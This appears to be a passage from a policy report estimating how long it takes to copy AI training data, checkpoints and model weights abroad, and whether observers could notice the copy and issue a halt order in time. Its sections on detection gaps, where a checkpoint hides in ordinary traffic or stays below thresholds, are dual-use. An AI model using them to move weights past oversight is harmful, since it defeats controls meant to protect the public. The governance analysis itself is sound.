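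The appliances are poorly suited to moving data across borders because providers normally ship them only within one country or customs area, such as the European Union. They also have to go back to a site in the same area, so a Snowball ordered for one of Amazon's American regions must return to Amazon within the United States. Once the data is uploaded, the customer can still copy it to a region in another country over the provider's network.

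With Amazon's Snowball, the key travels separately from the data. The device encrypts everything the customer writes to it and does not store the keys, and the customer downloads the unlock codes from an Amazon account. An order typically takes a week or more from request to loaded data. A company that already has enough drives can move the data faster itself.

### Sixty drives to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the best-documented case of AI data crossing a border on drives. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre with advanced Nvidia chips, which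 American export controls made hard to obtain in China.

The article says that the drives "contained 80 terabytes", which other outlets interpret differently. Chee (2025), in *Chinese Company Trains AI Model In Malaysia To Evade US Ban*, takes 80 TB as the total for all 60 drives. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* takes it as the amount on each drive and gives a total of 4.8 PB, which TechRadar and many others repeat. The figure could also mean 80 TB per suitcase, because the preceding sentence is about what each engineer carried.

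| Reading | Total | Data per drive | Drives on sale in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 TB in all | 80 TB | 1.3 TB | Ordinary portable drives |
| 80 TB per engineer | 320 TB | 5.3 TB | Ordinary desktop drives |
| 80 TB per drive | 4.8 PB | 80 TB | No hard drive, only the newest solid-state drives |

No hard drive could hold 80 TB. According to StorageReview's *Seagate Exos M 36TB HDDs Announced*, Seagate was then increasing production of 32 TB drives and sending samples of a 36 TB model to selected customers. Solid-state drives could hold that much, and Blocks and Files' *Kioxia unveils highest capacity SSD at 245.76 TB* notes that Phison and Solidigm had announced drives of about 122 TB the previous November. The 4.8 PB reading is therefore correct only if a company obtained 60 of the world's largest solid-state drives within four months of their announcement and reporters called them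 hard drives.

A total of 80 TB is the plainest and most likely reading of the sentence. However, three 32 TB drives could have held that much data, so 60 drives seems like a lot. The engineers may have used cheap portable drives, carried duplicates, or spread the data out so that the servers could read many drives at once. A total of 320 TB is also possible.

Fang and colleagues' comparison with a 100 Gb/s link appears to rest on the 4.8 PB figure, since such a link would carry 80 TB in a little over two hours. The case also no longer supports the 5 PB standard load. Cosmos, NVIDIA's video collection, is better evidence that datasets of that size exist.

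The engineers chose drives because they expected an internet transfer to take months, which is consistent with any of the three readings. Sending 80 TB in two months requires about 0.12 Gb/s, and sending 4.8 PB requires 7.4 Gb/s. A company with an ordinary business connection between China and Malaysia could well have been limited to the lower speed. Tom's Hardware adds that an online transfer would have attracted attention, but Huang and Lin report only the concern about speed.

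Preparation took much longer than the flight. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew that major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. People involved told the reporters that such plans take months. At 1.3 TB per drive, filling the drives would have taken a few hours if the company wrote to all of them at once. The company had already used the same data centre in July 2024, so much of the groundwork was in place. An official would have had weeks to act after learning of such a project when preparation began, but perhaps a day if the drives were already full.

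The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. That is less than a hundredth of the data they took out, even by the lowest estimate of that data. Moving the data out took a planned trip, but 500 gigabytes would fit on one pocket-sized drive or cross a 0.1 Gb/s connection in 11 hours, so the engineers could have brought the model home almost unnoticed.

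Within days of the article, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It pointed out that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions. It also said evading export controls was illegal and offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese firms to follow local laws, and objected to any pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

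Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, after the engineers' trip, and that officials seized servers that the shipper had falsely declared as electrical components. Those measures concern chips leaving Malaysia. The engineers would not have needed a permit, because they brought in data, used chips that stayed in place and took out a model.

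### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models (Vox, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*). Staff installed the model on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there on a classified network for national security research.

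Neither account gives the number or size of the drives, and OpenAI has not published o3's parameter count. The use of several briefcases more likely reflects spare copies or security than the volume of data. Even a ten-trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits takes up 20 TB, which fits on one solid-state drive of a kind that was already common.

Someone had to carry the weights in by hand because the laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, so speed was not the reason for this trip either. If the weights took up 2 TB and the journey lasted a day, the average was 0.19 Gb/s, slower than many home internet connections. The trip stayed within one country and had the government's full support, so it offers no evidence about customs. It confirms that a company can carry a frontier model's weights in hand luggage, and that disconnecting a site from the internet does not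 by itself keep weights in or out.

### Telescope data from the South Pole

Astronomers have flown data on the scale of the largest standard load. In April 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes from Hawaii to Spain and the South Pole, made the observations behind the first image of a black hole. Each site recorded at about 32 Gb/s by spreading the data over many drives, because a single hard drive writes far more slowly. The campaign produced about 5 PB on roughly half a tonne of drives. Aircraft carried the drives to processing centres in Massachusetts and in Bonn, Germany, because several telescopes had no link that could carry that much data in a reasonable time.

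The journey from the South Pole took far longer than the recording. No flights could collect the drives during the Antarctic winter, so they reached Massachusetts only in December, eight months after the observations. The project's 5 PB therefore averaged about 1.9 Gb/s over those eight months. Delays on less remote routes reduce the average speed in the same way. If a 5 PB consignment waits three weeks in a customs warehouse, it arrives later than it would have over a 100 Gb/s link, however fast the drives are.

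The same 5 PB would now fit on 21 solid-state drives weighing about 4 kg.

### When drives beat a link

If 5 PB takes five days from the start of writing to the end of reading, the drives match a link running at

5 PB × 8 bits ÷ 432,000 seconds = 93 Gb/s

Moving the data on drives in five days would be slightly faster than using a 100 Gb/s link at 80% of capacity, which would take 5.8 days. But filling 114 hard drives and then reading them takes 108 hours, which leaves only half a day for the flight and customs. To finish in five days, the company would need solid-state drives, or twice as many hard drives with half as much data on each.

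The break-even load for any link is the amount it can carry while the drives are on their way:

break-even load = throughput of the link × total time for the drives

Each figure in the table is the load above which drives are faster than the link, assuming the link runs at 80% of its capacity.

| Link | Drives take 1 day | Drives take 2 days | Drives take 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 9 TB | 17 TB | 43 TB |
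| 10 Gb/s | 86 TB | 170 TB | 430 TB |
| 100 Gb/s | 860 TB | 1.7 PB | 4.3 PB |
| 400 Gb/s | 3.5 PB | 6.9 PB | 17 PB |

A company with a 100 Gb/s link would not save time by flying a checkpoint, even one of 150 TB. At that speed, only large image and video datasets are worth carrying on drives. With 1 Gb/s between the two sites, drives become worthwhile at around the size of a one-trillion-parameter model's checkpoint. The comparison depends on the throughput achieved in practice. At the 0.75 Gb/s that Amazon's standard tool reached between Japan and Virginia, a 15 TB checkpoint would take about as long to send as a two-day courier trip.

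## Estimating the whole copy, from first file to verified checkpoint

Copying a whole project takes several steps, some of which can overlap. The first is to list the files the project needs and check which already have copies in the destination country. The training data goes first because it no longer changes, and the newest checkpoint goes last because each training step makes earlier checkpoints out of date. Software at the destination checks the files as they arrive. The copy is finished once the receiving cluster has loaded the checkpoint and run a training step to confirm that it works.

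The table applies two copy speeds to three projects. The fast case uses 80% of a 100 Gb/s link, or 10 GB/s. The slow case uses 10% of that link, or 1.25 GB/s, about the average speed of the climate archive copy.

| Project | Files to send | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 1.5 TB of weights | 2.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Run in progress | 150 TB checkpoint and 150 TB of tokens | 8 hours | 2.8 days |
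| Multimodal project | 5 PB of images, sound and video | 5.8 days | 46 days |

These times cover sending only. Checking and loading add minutes or hours, and files that are already abroad take no time at all.

### Which files are on the list

A checkpoint doesn't always contain the whole model. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model. Yao and He saved a full checkpoint of 923 GB for resuming training and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for running the model. The full checkpoint left out a table of about 100 GB that training never changes, so a team that received only the checkpoint would need to get the table separately.

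Yao and He also saved the full checkpoint to the training machine's internal drives instead of to shared storage, because doing so took only about 70 seconds. The newest copy of a project may therefore be on a different system from the older ones.

The 923 GB figure is a rare measurement of a checkpoint from a run that trained mostly with Muon. The model has 125 billion parameters, excluding the table and a small auxiliary part, so the checkpoint takes up about 7.4 bytes per parameter, close to the 8 bytes calculated earlier from the optimizer's design.

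### Copies already abroad

A chip needs a model's weights nearby to run the model, so a company that promises to process requests in a certain region must keep a copy of the weights there. Cloud companies publish such promises because many customers have to keep their data in one region. Officials can use these promises to work out where closed models are already stored.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud with a choice of regional, data zone or global processing. Regional requests run in the region the customer picks, and data zone requests run anywhere within the European Union or the United States, depending on the zone. Global requests can run in any region where Azure has the model, so the availability of global processing in a country doesn't show that a copy of the model is there. Microsoft has since added an Asia-Pacific data zone for frontier OpenAI models, which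 it announced with the release of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI makes a similar promise for its own service. According to its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, business customers can have the model run only on graphics processors in Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates. One version of the document lists only GPT-5.2 for the Emirates, and another lists the GPT-5.6 family.

The evidence for Anthropic's models is more mixed. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says that regional endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, guarantee processing in the chosen region and are available for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Google Cloud has endpoints that keep Claude requests within the EU. However, Anthropic's *Data residency* says that customers of its own service choose between processing in the United States and in any available geography. The AWS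 documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a Canadian region among the places that process requests from Canada, but only global processing for most other countries.

| Model | Where the documents place it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Sweden (Microsoft) | Strong, because processing is regional |
| GPT-5.5 | Somewhere in the EU (Microsoft) | Strong for the EU, but no single country is certain |
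| GPT-5.6 family | United Arab Emirates (OpenAI) | Strong |
| Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Regions with a regional endpoint (Anthropic) | Strong where a foreign region offers one |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Canada (AWS) | Good, because a Canadian region is a listed destination |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Japan, Ireland, Brazil and many others (AWS) | Weak, because processing is global |

A model's weights aren't necessarily in the country where its endpoint is listed. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Swedish endpoint for Claude uses global processing, so a request sent to Sweden may run on American machines. The same doubt applies to the models that the US government restricted in June 2026. AWS offered Claude Fable 5 in Virginia and Stockholm on its launch day, 9 June, three days before the export controls took effect. The weights may well have been in Sweden by then, but the announcement doesn't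 establish it. After the restrictions ended, the Japanese consultancy Classmethod found the model active in Ireland and Tokyo as well (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*).

The newest models may take longer to reach other countries. When GPT-6 Astra launched on Azure, StorageReview listed prices only for global processing and the US data zone. EUrouter's *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)* lists a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with processing limited to the EU. Because EUrouter is a reseller, its list is weaker evidence than Microsoft's documents.

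None of this evidence covers the optimizer state. According to *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's software for saving checkpoints, developers typically discard the optimizer state when they only want to run a model, so a data centre that only serves customers has no reason to hold it. The exceptions are foreign sites that also train models and company backups kept abroad, and a developer would have to disclose both. The documents also don't cover models still in training, which no customer can use yet.

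The developer's team may also be unable to continue training from a copy on a cloud company's servers abroad. The served weights may be in 4-bit or 8-bit precision, and the cloud company may control access to them.

### The pause for the final checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint hardly interrupts training. Training pauses while each chip copies its part of the model into its host machine's main memory, because the values must not change during the copy. It then resumes while the machines write the copy to storage. For a 405-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, Gaffney and colleagues measured a pause of about 13 seconds, followed by 173 seconds of writing in the background. A simpler method pauses training until the whole checkpoint is in storage, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 30 to 60 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model with an 840 GB checkpoint.

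MLCommons gives the example of a 16,000-chip cluster that saves a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. *Checkmate* (2025) proposes a way to save one after every training step. Separate machines receive the gradients that the training chips already exchange and apply the same updates to their own copy of the model, so the training chips do no extra work.

Sending the checkpoint abroad takes much longer than saving it, and sending an earlier one in advance doesn't help much. Adam and Muon multiply their running averages by a number slightly below 1 at every step, so those values change even when a gradient is zero, and the difference between two checkpoints is about as large as a whole checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also lists saves of 5 to 20 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. These contain only the parameters that changed, which suits training that adjusts a small part of a model.

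Sending the gradients, as *Checkmate* does inside a data centre, would not work over an ordinary international link either. For a ten-trillion-parameter model, the 16-bit gradients from a single training step total 20 TB and would take 33 minutes to send at 10 GB/s, which is much longer than the step itself.

The project pauses while the final checkpoint crosses the border, because any training the original site did in the meantime would be lost when the new site started from the checkpoint it received. Sending 150 TB takes 4.2 hours in the fast case and 33 hours in the slow one. Even the slow case is only about 1.5% of a three-month run. A developer with an older checkpoint already abroad could skip the pause and repeat the training done since that checkpoint.

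### Checking that the copy is complete and usable

Copying software compares checksums file by file, so most of the checking overlaps with the sending, but it still slows the copy down. The petabyte test in Illinois averaged 72 Gb/s with checksums. At that rate, sending 300 TB takes 9.3 hours instead of 8.3.

Files that fail the check must be resent, and the time this adds depends on their size. At the failure rate in the Globus records, about 240 checks would fail in a 300 TB copy. Orbax normally groups a checkpoint into files of about 2 GiB, and resending 240 of those takes less than a minute at 10 GB/s. If the files were 100 GB each, resending them would take 40 minutes.

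Checksums confirm that each file arrived intact, but a checkpoint with a missing file is still unusable. Orbax therefore writes a new checkpoint to a temporary location and marks it complete only after every machine has finished its part and one machine has merged their lists of contents into a single index. When a cluster loads the checkpoint, Orbax compares the checkpoint's structure with the model that the training program expects and normally treats any mismatch as an error.

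The best test of a copied checkpoint is to continue training from it. Yao and He resumed from a checkpoint and found that it reproduced the next step of the live run. A team abroad could run the same test if the original site sent the result of its next step, which is only a few numbers. On different chips, or with the model split differently, the two results will be very close but may not be identical, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added.

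### Loading on a different cluster

The new cluster may have more or fewer chips, or split the model among them differently. NVIDIA's software, like that of Tao and colleagues, can adapt the checkpoint as it loads, according to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026). *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a system that also re-splits the record of how far the run had got through its training data.

Tao and colleagues did not test this step, but Gaffney and colleagues timed it. They saved a 70-billion-parameter model split across 128 chips and loaded it in several arrangements.

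| Loaded onto | Saved in small pieces | Saved in one piece per chip |
|---|---|---|
| The same arrangement of 128 chips | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 128 chips, split differently | 13 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 32 chips | 14 seconds | 34 seconds |

The software has to read a whole saved piece at a time, so the size of the pieces affects loading time. If a chip needs one row of a matrix and the saved piece contains four, the software reads all four and discards three. Smaller pieces avoid this waste, but the developer has to choose them when saving. Without them, loading took about three times as long, which adds little to a transfer that takes hours.

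Storage speed sets the minimum loading time. The largest published figure, 877 GiB/s from MLPerf Storage v3.0, is a write speed, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*. The same system, from the storage company Everpure, read the checkpoint of a 1.25-trillion-parameter model at 588 GiB/s (632 GB/s), in 29 seconds. The MLPerf test writes ten checkpoints and reads them back to simulate a recovery. Before reading, it clears any copies left in the machines' memory where necessary, so that they have to read from storage (NVIDIA, 2026).

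Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora supercomputer reached similar speeds in the previous round of the benchmark, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. Its faster storage system read at 600 GB/s using an eighth of its servers. StorageReview warns against comparing results from the two rounds because the simulated chips changed, but both suggest that a well-equipped site could load a 150 TB checkpoint in about four minutes. Companies can also rent storage this fast, as a service open to anyone on Azure wrote checkpoints at 642 GiB/s in the latest round.

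Ordinary cloud storage is slower. Gaffney and colleagues took 117 seconds to load the 405-billion-parameter model from Google's cloud storage onto 64 chips with a combined 2.6 TB of memory. The model had to fit in that memory, so the speed was at most 22 GB/s. At that rate, a 150 TB checkpoint would take about two hours. Larger clusters can read faster, but too many machines reading at once can overload the storage. Loading 32 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model across a large cluster took 231 seconds when every machine read from storage, and 47 seconds when one group of machines read the files and passed them on to the others.

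Running an unfinished model without continuing to train it requires a different conversion, from training files to weights arranged for the machines that serve users. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that does this at the receiving end, once for each checkpoint. Yao and He's software took 236 seconds to export the 225 GB of weights when it gathered and wrote them one layer at a time. At that pace, exporting the 20 TB of 16-bit weights from a ten-trillion-parameter model would take almost six hours, far longer than sending them in the fast case. A developer of such a model would probably have many machines write at once.

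### A finished model

The weights of a finished model, 1.5 TB in 4-bit precision, take 2.5 to 20 minutes to send. Checking and loading take a few minutes more, so the whole process takes about five minutes to half an hour.

This result depends most on whether a copy is already abroad, because the time then falls to zero. An official should start by assuming that one is if companies already serve the model from another country. The numerical precision of the weights matters less. If the developer sends the 16-bit weights of a model the size of Kimi K3, the amount of data grows to 5.6 TB and the sending time to between 9 and 75 minutes.

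The estimate is most likely to be too low for a company that has never copied large files over the route. At the 0.75 Gb/s that Amazon's standard tool reached between Japan and Virginia, 1.5 TB takes 4.4 hours. With the default window on a transpacific connection, it takes about 15 hours. Both are much longer than 20 minutes, but an official who needs a day to draft an order would still be too late.

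### A run in progress

The standard example is a ten-trillion-parameter model with a 150 TB checkpoint and 150 TB of tokens. The loading times assume either fast storage or ordinary cloud storage.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Training at the original site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the tokens | 4.2 hours | 33 hours | Continues |
| Save the final checkpoint | A few minutes | Up to half an hour | Stops |
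| Send the checkpoint | 4.2 hours | 33 hours | Stopped |
| Load it and run a test step | A few minutes | 2 hours | Stopped |
| Total | About 8.5 hours | About 2.9 days | Stopped for 4.5 to 36 hours |

The next table shows how the sending time changes with what has to travel.

| What has to travel | Size | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and tokens | 300 TB | 8.3 hours | 67 hours |
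| Same tokens, one-trillion-parameter model | 165 TB | 4.6 hours | 37 hours |
| Checkpoint only, because the tokens are already abroad | 150 TB | 4.2 hours | 33 hours |
| Checkpoint only, with Muon | 80 TB | 2.2 hours | 18 hours |
| 16-bit weights only | 20 TB | 33 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The choice of files changes the estimated copy time by a factor of 15, and the transfer speed changes it by a factor of 8. An official who knows the link speed but not the parameter count, the optimizer or where the training data is stored could easily be wrong by most of a day. The parameter count is the hardest of these to find out for a closed model.

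The total also overstates how long the project must wait before it can resume. A run that reads 150 TB of tokens over 90 days needs about 19 MB/s, or 0.15 Gb/s, which even a slow international connection can supply. Training abroad could therefore resume once the checkpoint and a few days' worth of tokens had arrived, with the rest following during the run. In this example, that would be about four and a half hours after the checkpoint left, instead of eight and a half hours after the first file did.

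### A multimodal project

A 5 PB dataset takes 5.8 days to send in the fast case and 46 days in the slow one. Sending a 150 TB checkpoint afterwards adds 4.2 hours or 33 hours. Training can continue at the original site while the dataset transfers, so the pause is the same as for a text model.

Shipping hard drives takes about a week, including 108 hours to fill and read them and perhaps two days for the flight and customs. That is no faster than the fast link but more than five weeks faster than the slow one. A company with a slow link could ship the dataset on drives and send only the final checkpoint over the network, which would take about eight days in total.

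This estimate depends most on how much data has to be sent. An outsider may know the size of a video collection only to within a factor of about three. The project may also have already used much of the data, or have a copy at another site. If only 1 PB is left to send, the fast case takes 28 hours and the slow case 9 days.

Delays can have as large an effect. Three weeks in customs would make a one-week trip take a month, and a network copy could take much longer than estimated if the developer has not packed small image files into archives.

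As with text, training abroad doesn't have to wait for the whole dataset. A run that reads 5 PB over 90 days needs an average of 5.1 Gb/s, about half the slow case's bandwidth. So a project whose link takes 46 days to copy everything could resume training within two or three days of its last checkpoint if the first part of the data was already there.

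## Who could notice a copy and whether a halt order could arrive in time

A halt order can stop a copy only if it takes effect before the last file crosses the border. Someone has to notice the copy, officials have to decide what to do, and the developer has to receive the order and obey it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to serve and comply < copying time

Copying takes anywhere from a few minutes for a finished model to several weeks for a video dataset on a slow link. The time needed to notice the copying and deliver a halt order is harder to estimate. The time to notice is the least certain part, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged and training can continue from it. The only traces are a log entry showing that some account read the file, the traffic or drives that carried the copy, and whatever appears at the destination.

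Log entries showing checkpoint reads are weak evidence of copying on their own, because machines routinely read checkpoints when a run restarts after a failure and when staff test the model or convert it for customers. An observer therefore has to look for an unusual destination or an unusual total amount of data.

### What each observer can see

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
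| Developer's security staff | Which files left, who read them, when, and where they went | Copies outside the systems they monitor |
| Cloud or data centre operator | Volume, timing and destination of traffic, the customer's identity, the chips in use | What the files contain |
| Network carrier | Orders for new links, the two ends of each link, the volume it carries | What the files contain, or which project they belong to |
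| Customs | Declared equipment, the number of drives, the sender and the recipient | Whether a drive is full or empty |
| Intelligence or regulatory agency | Whatever the others report or hand over | Anything that nobody recorded |

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size, timing or endpoints. An encrypted 15 TB checkpoint is still about 15 TB, so an observer who knows the size of a developer's checkpoints can look for transfers that add up to about that size.

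**The developer's security staff** are best placed to notice a copy, because they work on the systems where the files sit unencrypted. How much they notice depends on what the company records. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and sorted protective measures for model weights into five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL2, a company logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and monitors copies of them across its network. SL3 adds automatic detection of unusual behaviour, and SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs.

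Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward SL5, estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and said that some researchers still kept weights on their own machines and laptops (Thiergart, 2025). Her estimate is informal and more than a year old, so practice has probably improved. A company at SL2 could discover afterwards that someone had copied its weights, but it might not get an alert during the copying.

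RAND wrote for companies that want to keep thieves out. If a company's own management orders the transfer, the security staff see an approved job and have no reason to raise an alarm. They are then useful to an official mainly as witnesses. Their logs can show what left and when, if the official has the power to demand them, and an employee who objects to the transfer can report it.

**The cloud operator** could independently notice a copy when the developer rents its computers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that providers already record who the customer is, what hardware it reserved and for how long, and, to keep the equipment working, how much data enters and leaves the cluster. They do not collect the customer's code or data, because that would violate its privacy. A provider that charges by the gigabyte also has billing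 records for every copy from one region to another, and it knows when a customer asks for more storage in a foreign region.

A landlord who only rents out the building sees much less: power use, visitors, deliveries and new cables. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside operator.

**The network carrier** may be the first to notice signs of a copy, because a new international link usually takes one to three months to arrange and the order specifies both ends and the capacity. Once the link is running, the carrier can measure how much of that capacity is in use. This monitoring only covers companies that lease their links. The large technology companies run much of the world's international capacity themselves, so a copy between their own data centres may never pass through an outside carrier's equipment.

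**Customs officers** can't tell a full hard drive from a blank one by its look or weight. A shipment of 114 drives weighing 80 kg comes with a declaration, a sender, a recipient and a date, so an officer can ask why a company is sending it. But a 15 TB checkpoint fits on one drive, which is an ordinary thing for a traveller to carry. The engineers who flew data to Malaysia in 2025 became known through a newspaper, not a customs report.

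**An intelligence or regulatory agency** rarely sees a copy directly, but unlike the other observers, it can combine what each of them knows. A new foreign link, a large storage request abroad and a rented cluster at the same location each have ordinary explanations, but together they justify asking the developer about them. The agency also receives tips, and the US government's fastest action against an AI model so far began with a tip.

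### How a copy compares with normal traffic

The table shows the average traffic that each standard load adds if the copy is spread over one day.

| Load | Average over a day |
|---|---|
| 1.5 TB | 0.14 Gb/s |
| 15 TB | 1.4 Gb/s |
| 150 TB | 14 Gb/s |
| 5 PB | 463 Gb/s |

Whether 1.4 Gb/s stands out depends on what else the site sends. It is 1.4% of a 100 Gb/s link, and about as much as 280 people use when they watch video at 5 Mb/s. A chat service that sends each user 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, would need about 870,000 people receiving replies at the same moment to generate 1.4 Gb/s of bare text, although the formatting that software adds to each piece can multiply the traffic. Operators of a site that serves only text should therefore be able to spot a checkpoint leaving. At a site that also generates images and video, daily variation in traffic could hide the same checkpoint.

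A site used only for training should have the least outgoing traffic. Seferis and Fist argue that a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world, so they would treat any job that looks like training but sends data out as suspicious. The rule is a good starting point but too strict for some companies. A developer that backs up one 15 TB checkpoint an hour to a second site sends 360 TB a day, an average of 33 Gb/s, and one more copy would add only 4% to that day's traffic.

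Copying the 5 PB dataset would stand out on almost any network. A 400 Gb/s link would need more than a day to carry it, and at 80 Gb/s the copy would fill most of a 100 Gb/s link for nearly six days. It would stand out less at a company that already moves data on that scale. During OpenAI's move between cloud providers, 5 PB would have been less than 1% of the data transferred.

An observer also can't tell a forbidden copy from a permitted one by its size. Companies copy weights abroad to serve foreign customers, send datasets to foreign research teams and keep backups in other countries. American rules gave them little reason to report any of this. The Biden administration planned a rule creating an export control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A developer's 1.5 TB transfer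 to its own data centre in Sweden would have looked like normal business in the spring of 2026, but on the evening of 12 June it might have broken an order that very few people had read.

### Proposals for detecting a move

The proposal from Seferis and Fist addresses a related problem: a developer might split a training run into smaller jobs to stay below the amount of computation at which some regulations apply. Their two-stage method uses records that cloud providers already keep.

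In the first stage, the provider compares each job with thresholds for total computation, computation per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only some of them counts as potentially training. The suggested threshold for total computation is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report a run. In the second stage, the software adds up the computation of one customer's suspected training jobs that follow one another. It does the same for those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or the computation runs fast enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, someone inspects the customer.

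A project that stops in one country and resumes in another produces two large jobs, and the method should flag the second if a single provider hosts both. If different providers host them, the method works only if the providers pool their records. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers only partly do this today, and that getting the United States, the European Union and China to share such records is a political problem. The method would detect the resumed training rather than the copy, so the files would already be abroad.

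The check on data exchange would probably miss a single checkpoint. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold equal to the size of a frontier model times the number of training updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude. For a ten-trillion-parameter model with 20 TB of 16-bit weights and 200,000 updates, the product is 4 million TB, and a thousandth of that is still 4,000 TB. This threshold suits their aim of catching jobs that exchange updates throughout a run. An agency concerned with one-time transfers would need a second threshold, about the size of one checkpoint, and would have to accept more false alarms.

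They generally accept false alarms, because only a few companies can train frontier models and an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a missed run. The argument is reasonable, but they support it with scenarios rather than tests on real cloud records, so the number of ordinary transfers the method would flag each week is unknown. The RAND measures have a longer history, since many are standard practice in computer security, but RAND's experts disagreed more about the details at higher levels.

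### How fast the US government acted in June 2026

The best evidence on how quickly officials can act is the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its more restricted Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). The times below are US Eastern and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

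| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

The government issued a binding order about a day after receiving a tip, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign that the government saw a threat. Under either account, Anthropic knew that the government wanted the models gone at least four hours and 21 minutes before it was legally bound to act. In that time, a 100 Gb/s link at 80% of capacity can carry 157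 TB, slightly more than the checkpoint of a ten-trillion-parameter model. There is no sign that Anthropic moved any files, but a developer that wanted to would have had the same warning.

Several things made the action unusually quick. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Amazon and at least five other companies had called officials, so the evidence arrived without an investigation. The National Security Agency had also been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according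 to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials should therefore not plan on a decision taking much less than a day.

Issuing the order so quickly left it open to legal challenge. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce which laws it had relied on and whether it had followed the required interagency and public notice process, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Commerce's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and a lawsuit followed on 23 June. On 26 June, after assessing the risk of diversion, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,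 Not Peace Treaty* (2026)), so lifting the order took far longer than issuing it.

Most of the legal criticism concerns customers' access to the models, not the files. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes the letter as requiring a licence for any export, reexport or transfer within a country. Harvard Law Review notes that it covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. It is doubtful that a person who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein thinks export control law applies most clearly to the weights. An order against copying files would therefore probably be easier to defend in law than the June order. However, the provision that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence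 users in certain countries, which is an odd basis for a worldwide ban.

The June action is weaker evidence of how long it would take to notice a copy. Fable was a public product, and a well-informed company phoned the government about it within days of its release. A copy of a secret checkpoint has no users, and possibly nobody outside the developer knows it exists.

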